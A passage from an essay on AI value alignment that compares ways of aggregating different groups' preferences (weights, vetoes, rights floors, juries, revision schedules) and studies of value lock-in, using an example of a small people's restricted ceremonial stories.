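Under the other two rules, adding generations does not change the verdict. Someone still loses 50 units if the model retells the stories, and the council has still refused.

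### Weights

A developer can keep the sum but count some people's gains and losses more heavily. The strongest argument for this is that the members' 50 units may leave out part of what their people loses as a group, and a higher weight could openly correct the undercount. Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving priority to the people most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

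In the stories case, a weight of 5 raises the members' loss to 1,000 and reverses the verdict. In a vote, each member would need 250 votes to reverse it. Either number is hard to defend except on the grounds that it produces the right answer, so whoever picks the weight is in effect choosing the verdict.

Weights also go out of date as a product grows. If ten million outsiders gained 1 unit each, each member's loss would have to count more than 50,000 times as much as an outsider's gain for the group's losses to outweigh the total gain. A model's user base can grow a thousandfold in a few years, but a people cannot grow nearly as fast.

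Weights for future people can also be too large. If every generation is the same size and each person counts equally, the living make up a quarter of the total over four generations but only 1 per cent over a hundred. A proxy voting for future people based on a guess about what those people will want would then outvote everyone alive, including the council. A developer could prevent this by giving future people a fixed share of the total weight, such as a fifth, but no calculation shows that a fifth is better than a tenth.

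Weights that vary between options cause a less obvious problem. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) considers a robot that combines moral theories and gives less weight to a theory where circumstances make it unreliable. The paper shows that the robot can then choose an action even though every theory ranks the same alternative higher.

The same thing could happen with groups. Suppose members score a compromise 2 and a refusal 1, while outsiders score them 10 and 9. If members get 90 per cent of the weight when the developer judges the compromise, but 50 per cent when it judges the refusal, the compromise scores 2.8 and the refusal 5. The refusal wins even though both groups prefer the compromise. Szabo and Modgil think such results can be reasonable for moral theories, but with groups they would be hard to justify to the people concerned. A developer that weights groups should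 use the same weights for every option in a decision.

### Vetoes

A veto lets a group stop a decision no matter how much others would gain from it. The best argument for one is that some things do not belong to everyone, so the public has no right to divide them up. A veto also works without a common scale for comparing gains and losses, and it does not weaken as the model's audience grows.

A group's veto could depend on its size. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society could decide which options it consents to. Under one of their rules, a group of s people out of n can block an option if every member disapproves of it and there are enough other options that every member likes better. These must make up more than

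1 − s/n

of all the options. A tenth of the population can therefore block an option only if more than nine tenths of the options are better in the eyes of every member.

The proportional rule works for sizeable minorities. Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 cases in which people had judged four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these cases, a rule that accepts every answer approved by at least half of the people accepted one that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule.

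The rule does not protect the four members. If the only options are allowing and refusing the retelling, the members prefer only half of the options to allowing it, so they could block it only if they made up more than half of the population. Under a variant that compares the group's size with the number of people who approve, they would need to be more than a third of the population if everyone else approved. Under the original rule, four people in 1,000 could block the retelling only if the developer offered at least 251 options and all four ranked the retelling last. A veto that protects a very small people therefore has to be based on that people's authority over the matter rather than its size.

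The usual objection to vetoes is hold-out, in which someone whose agreement is necessary demands an excessive price for it. If the council were willing to sell permission, any payment between 200 and 996 units would leave both sides better off, and the council could demand 990. With one council, this is just hard bargaining. But suppose ten peoples each have a veto over releasing a shared archive, which would produce a net benefit of 796 units. If each people demands 100, the total is 1,000 and the release fails, even though all ten might have accepted less.

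The developer can avoid most of this by letting each people veto only the use of its own recordings. Nine peoples could then go ahead without the tenth. The developer should also distinguish holding out for more money from an ordinary refusal, such as that of a people that would not sell its ceremonies at any price.

A veto is hardest to defend when outsiders need the knowledge to survive, a problem that does not arise when they want it for entertainment. If a restricted ceremony identified a plant that cured a fatal disease, few people would accept that 996 outsiders should die to keep the plant secret. The developer could ask the council to disclose only the plant. If the council still refused, a court should decide, since the developer would have an interest in the outcome.

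### A floor of individual rights

A floor is a set of limits that no total, vote or council may override. A floor of individual rights protects dissenters from their own leaders and minorities from the majority. It is also useful for people not yet born, because their basic needs are easier to predict than their preferences.

Kazeev and Phan defend a different floor, made up of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, a model should be as competent as possible. It may not lie, however much good the lie would do, and it can decline if it cannot help without breaking a limit. Above the floor, they want models to adapt to different cultures, for example in how the models weigh family duties against independence.

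Kazeev and Phan argue that anyone who wants AI systems to reflect diverse values needs some minimum standard, because many popular values are harmful. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that matched local opinion would endorse it in some countries. But they report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring the model to follow the law would not stop it from recommending physical punishment there. Kazeev and Phan would have to rely on the evidence that physical punishment harms children, whereas a right not to be hit would rule it out more directly.

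Neither kind of floor protects the stories. A model can retell them accurately, honestly and usually lawfully. And if the right over the stories belongs to the people collectively, retelling them need not violate any individual member's rights. Once the floor was satisfied, the developer would need another rule to decide, and using the sum would allow the retelling.

A floor can also override a group's norms. A guarantee of equal access to information for men and women might require the model to tell a woman a story that custom reserves for men. A floor of factual accuracy would require the model to give the archaeologists' date for a people's arrival in their valley, even if, in their own history, they have always lived there.

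Critics describe Kazeev and Phan's floor as a bundle of Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from within a tradition, but reply that each item can be checked against something other than public opinion. This reply works well for the date of a migration but much less well for the stories, because showing that a story is accurate does not show that the model should tell it.

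A developer can reduce these conflicts by keeping the floor short and using it to restrict what the model does to people, instead of requiring the model to reveal everything it knows. Where a law requires a model to leave something out, Kazeev and Phan want the developer to omit as little as it can and to disclose the omission where possible. Similarly, a model could acknowledge that these stories exist, say that it does not retell them, and explain why.

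### Different behaviour for different communities

The developer might not need one rule for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to friends deciding where to eat, who can go to different restaurants if they disagree strongly. Similarly, a developer could train separate models for separate communities, or have one model behave differently for each. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group raters by demographics or preferences and fit a reward model to each group. This approach is most attractive when a community's choice mainly affects its own members, such as how formally a model addresses elders. A small community can then have a model that suits it without having to persuade a majority outside it.

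It does not solve the stories case. If the members' model declined to retell the stories and the outsiders' model retold them, the outsiders would still gain 996 units and the members would still lose 200. The members object to what outsiders learn, so they need a say over the outsiders' model.

Separate models can also limit people to their community's official view. If the developer assigned a young member to her people's model because of her ethnicity, she might hear only the council's side of an argument about the custom. She should be able to choose a different model. Individual personalisation gives her more freedom, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it may reinforce what users already believe. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists protecting minority values without excessive personalisation, or making group models easier to manipulate, as an unsolved problem.

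Conitzer and colleagues add that separate AI systems with competing goals may conflict when they interact. They also note that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody.

### Applying the rules in order

A developer can apply several rules in sequence instead of using a single rule for every decision. It can first remove any option that violates a short list of minimum individual rights, then any option refused by a group with authority over the matter. Finally, it can choose among the remaining options by a vote, a sum or another method, giving extra weight to future people's interests when a choice would be hard to undo.

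In the stories case, the floor rules out none of the options, but the council's refusal rules out retelling the stories. The model could still decline without explanation, or tell users that the stories exist and whom to ask. If the council accepts both responses, the developer can let the public choose between them. The "whom to ask" answer, which came first under group-aware consensus, would be a strong candidate. If three or more options remain, Arrow's conditions still conflict, but the disagreement is then about how the model should decline, not who controls the stories.

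This order gives great power to whoever decides that a matter belongs to a group. A government could claim that its country's history belongs to the nation and forbid models from discussing a massacre. The developer should therefore require more than strong feelings before recognising a veto. A people's claim to its own restricted ceremonies is much stronger than a government's claim over evidence of what it did to others.

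The order also does little for groups with no governing body to refuse on their behalf, such as the scattered speakers of a minority language. The developer then has to use weights instead, and it should publish them so that the speakers can challenge them.

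## Keeping the result open to later generations

A developer that has chosen a rule for its model still has to decide how hard the rule should be to change. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. By his reckoning, most of the adults who had adopted a given law would be dead by then. A similar argument applies to AI, because the developer's guesses about what people born in 2126 will want may be wrong, and people who can change the system can correct them.

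Madison replied that people's rights would lapse with the laws they rested on, and that each expiry would start a fight over whether to restore them. A small people has good reason to share this worry. If the restriction on its stories lapsed in 2045 and the model's answers made them public, a later generation could bring back the restriction, but the stories would no longer be secret.

Legal theorists also disagree about whether a constitution keeps its original meaning or changes with society. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mixture for national AI models, using Denmark as its example. Commitments to human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while the rest of a model's constitution would be regularly open to revision. In the stories case, the developer could fix the people's authority to decide but leave the decision open.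 Later members of that people could then lift the restriction whenever they liked, but outsiders could not.

### How today's values could lock in

AI could cause value lock-in even if no one forbids later generations to change their values. A developer trains a model on people's present values, users absorb some of those values from the model, and their answers then train the next model. After several rounds, the developer would find that people agreed with its model and might mistake that agreement for independent support.

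Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how such a loop can mislead everyone in it. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes her own noisy observations. The AI system pools everybody's beliefs and reports the result, and each person adjusts her belief towards the report without realising that it already includes her own. She therefore counts her evidence twice, and the AI system pools the doubled evidence in the next round. If λ₁ is how much the AI system trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts it, everyone ends up confidently wrong when

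(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

A trust level of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Levels just above 0.1 are enough with 100 people, and about 0.032 would be enough with the 1,000 people in the stories case. Real people may trust a pooled opinion less as the pool grows, and they can check facts elsewhere. The theorem also concerns a number with a true value, and people dispute whether moral questions have true answers.

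Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. At all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend in variety turned downwards. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. These results are suggestive, but something else may have changed on the same dates.

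Experiments have tested individual steps in the loop. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend anything. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The chat group then gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. This shift is too brief to be lock-in, but it matters to a developer that uses a chatbot to interview people about their values, as Moral Graph Elicitation did, because the interview may record their answers when the effect is largest.

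Using AI can also change what people want from it. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a human next time, although the researchers only asked them immediately afterwards. More reassuringly, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which groups of only AI models lost variety, while groups that included people kept more of it. Each link in the loop is plausible, but none of these experiments follows real users through several generations of models.

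### A model of social norms under heavy AI use

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate the loop over a longer period. Each of 1,000 imaginary people has a personal AI assistant. Three lists of 60 numbers describe her situation: V, the values she holds; M, her assistant's picture of those values; and E, the values that would suit her circumstances best. E drifts slowly and can also jump, for example when a new technology appears. At each step, the assistant updates its picture:

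new M = M + λ(V − M).

The person's values change too:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(A − V) + noise.

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, which Tomašev and colleagues call "alignment strength", w is how fast she learns from her circumstances, and s is how strongly her neighbours' average values, A, attract her. The assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, which is always slightly out of date. If everyone's circumstances change steadily in the same way, the average person ends up

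(1 + α/λ) / w

steps behind. The table uses the default w of 0.05. Its last column follows from the same equations for a single shock, ignoring noise and further change.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps behind a steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
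| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an influential assistant that learns slowly leaves people six times as far behind changing circumstances as they would be without it. They prove that under steady change, any increase in the assistant's influence (α) increases the total error, though faster learning removes much of the added error. People in the model would have little reason to complain, because they judge the assistant by how well it matches their values, not their circumstances. At the default settings, they would choose to use it 99.8 per cent of the time.

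After an extreme shock, simulated people with an α of 0.5 stayed far from their new circumstances for the remaining 120 steps of the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues describe these people as trapped, but also prove that the effects of any shock eventually fade in the basic model. In that model, non-adaptive alignment therefore causes a long delay, and people fail to catch up only if their circumstances keep changing.

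A constitution that never changes has a more lasting effect. In one extension, the assistant's picture of each person also moves towards a constitution, represented as a fixed list of the developer's values. If that pull is as strong as the default learning rate, people settle halfway between the developer's values and those that suit their circumstances, and the gap doesn't close over time. This is the most relevant result for value elicitation, because developers write the answers they collect into constitutions and similar documents.

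Small groups also risk losing their distinct views when neighbours' influence is much stronger than learning from circumstances, because everyone then ends up at the population's average. If +1 means keeping the ceremonial stories restricted and −1 means sharing them freely, four members starting at +1 and 996 outsiders starting at −1 have an average of −0.992, so the members would end up almost where the outsiders started.

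Institutions can slow down as well, because they partly follow people's values. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions adapt to people as fast as people adapt to circumstances, then without AI influence society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. At the default settings it changes at a third of that speed, and with an α of 0.5 at a seventh.

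Tomašev and colleagues' remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's influence falls and its learning rate rises when a person's values are far from what her circumstances require (E). The equations treat that distance as known, but in practice somebody would have to measure it. They also treat E as the right direction of change. If a society turned against a minority, E could move towards persecution, and an assistant that held people to their earlier values would do some good. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, which is a strong reason to make some protections hard to undo.

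The simulation also assumes that everyone uses an assistant. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), about a quarter of surveyed American adults and over half of British adults report using AI every day. Nobody in the simulation is born or dies, which is a more serious limitation for questions about later generations. The simulation can't show what happens to children who have never known life without an assistant.

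### Replacing the jury

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that developers need a cheap way to update a model's values, since they may otherwise postpone the work. Freedman's method has three stages:

1. People compare pairs of answers. From their choices, the developer fits a few shared scoring functions, each capturing one way in which preferences vary, and represents each person as a short list of weights on those functions.
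2. When a user asks something, the model drafts several different answers. A jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.
3. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the scoring functions, fits only the new people's weights and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six scoring functions stood for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand, giving most 16th-century jurors a strong attachment to authority and purity. Freedman then used questions on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce to estimate each juror's weights, and the estimates correctly ordered 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of new answers.

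Juries of 30 voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same usual winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, they agreed in only one of three cases. On gender equality, two rules usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite and the other two chose the 20th-century jury's. The 21st-century jury's favourite lost under all four. The voting rule therefore matters most when generations disagree, which is when the developer most needs a fair one. But the invented jurors' values fitted the six functions perfectly, so the test does not show that the method can follow real moral change.

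Freedman also proposes dropping jurors after a fixed number of rounds. If the population's values move by at most δ per round and jurors serve for ω rounds, old opinions add at most

(ω − 1)δ / 2

to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With yearly rounds and five-year terms, that is at most two years' worth of change. Shorter terms reduce this error but leave a smaller jury, which may represent the population less accurately.

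The designer still chooses the jurors, the calibration questions, the voting rule and how the model drafts its answers. The designer also chooses the scoring functions, which matter even more because they stay fixed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that updating a model's values changes their content but still treats them as a target to optimise, when the concepts themselves may need revision. Freedman's method is open to this objection because if later people care about something that none of the original functions captures, new weights cannot express it and the error formula won't include it.

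A jury does not protect a very small people either. A jury of 30 drawn at random from the 1,000 people in the stories case has only about an 11 per cent chance of including any of the four members. Before the jury votes, the developer should therefore remove the answers that the council has refused.

### Satisfying different people at different times

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggest judging an AI system by a series of decisions, so that it can reflect different people's values at different times. A group that would lose every vote might then get its way some of the time. The designer specifies how to measure each person's satisfaction so far, when to check it, and how to combine the results into a score.

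In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food and multiplies the counts to get a score. If each friend has had theirs twice in the first ten dinners, the score is 2⁵, or 32. If one friend has never had theirs, the score is zero, however often the others have. Checking only at the end would allow years of neglect, while checking after every dinner could make a good score impossible.

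Klassen and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it in an experiment, and they leave all three choices open. The assistant must also remember whose turn it is. Klassen and colleagues warn that people with similar preferences are easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to make people more alike.

Taking turns works well for choices that leave later choices open, such as which community's festival a model mentions in a greeting. It doesn't work for the secret stories, because a single turn for the outsiders would end the secrecy permanently. The same problem arises between generations, since a later generation's turn is worth little if an earlier one has already made the decision irreversible.

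### Expiry dates, reviews and thresholds

If nobody acts, a rule with an expiry date lapses, while a rule with a scheduled review stays in force. Michigan automatically asks its voters every 16 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. According to WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if its time for a constitutional convention* (2026), the interval was meant to be long enough to see whether the structure of government was working. Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026) reports that voters said no on 3 November 2026. Michigan Business Network notes that the rejected question returns in 2042, so nobody will have to persuade politicians to ask it again.

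An interval of sixteen years is too long for AI, since ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. A developer could repeat its value elicitation with new participants every year or two, and sooner if a model gains an ability that changes what a rule means in practice. The new participants should answer before they see the current rules or discuss them with a chatbot.

Expiry dates suit permissions better than protections. If the council licenses a story for five years, the licence should lapse unless the council renews it. The restriction should have no expiry date, though the developer should ask the council from time to time whether it still wants the restriction. If nobody replies, the model should keep declining. Wherever a rule might lapse, the developer should choose the fallback that later people could most easily reverse.

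Later generations also need to know why a rule exists. Beltoft and colleagues want each provision to have a traceable source and want developers not to change provisions silently. An engineer in 2060 who found an unexplained ban on certain stories might delete it as pointless, or keep it long after the people had dropped it. A note giving the council's decision, its date and whatever reasons the council was willing to publish would prevent both mistakes.

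Beltoft and colleagues would also label each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is contested if informed people still disagree about it along social group lines and evidence could not resolve the disagreement. The constitution then includes the minority's version alongside the main one, and the same body drafts both so that the minority's is not worse written. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until the developer knows where and how people will use the model. Recording dissent gives a later generation an alternative it could adopt, but doesn't control what the model does now. If the main version allowed retelling and the minority version forbade it, the stories could still become public.

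Fundamental changes usually require more support than ordinary ones. But in the stories case, 996 of the 1,000 people are outsiders, and a two-thirds majority is only 667, so the outsiders could lift the restriction by themselves. Lifting it should instead require the consent of the other four. For other rules, the developer can set the threshold according to how reversible the change is. A simple majority might be enough to change a model's tone, while releasing information that nobody could withdraw might need two votes several years apart. The list of hard-to-change protections should be short, because if protections are easier to add than to remove, each generation will leave more of them to the next.

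Open revision also lets people take part in bad faith. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens were malicious, provided that three quarters of the committee reviewing their proposals meant well. Stability therefore depends heavily on how the developer chooses the committee.

### How a failure would show

To detect lock-in, a developer could record its 2026 model's answers to 50 questions about values, then put the same questions to a new random sample of people every two years. If people's answers kept moving towards the old model's answers, the model might be influencing their values. People might also be moving that way because the answers are good, or because opinion was already shifting, so the developer needs a comparison. Suppose agreement with the 2026 model rises from 40 to 70 per cent among daily users of AI but only from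 40 to 45 per cent among people who rarely use it. A general trend would not easily explain the extra 25 points, although people who like a model's values may also use it more. Randomly assigning volunteers to different versions of the model would give better evidence.

Such surveys should begin soon, because people who rarely use AI may become hard to find. They should measure the average opinion as well as how much opinions vary. Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of variety as an early warning of lock-in, but in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' values shifted in the same direction without becoming detectably more alike. Participants' opinions of the chatbots also did not predict how far their values shifted, so a developer cannot identify the most affected people by asking who likes its model best.

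The record of revisions can reveal other failures. Beltoft and colleagues point out that if one group's position is always the minority version, something may be wrong with the process. A series of reviews that change nothing is harder to interpret. Michigan's voters have not called a convention for more than 60 years, perhaps because the constitution works or because they are cautious. A developer can investigate by asking a new group to write rules without seeing the existing ones. If the new rules are very different, people may be keeping the old ones out of habit.
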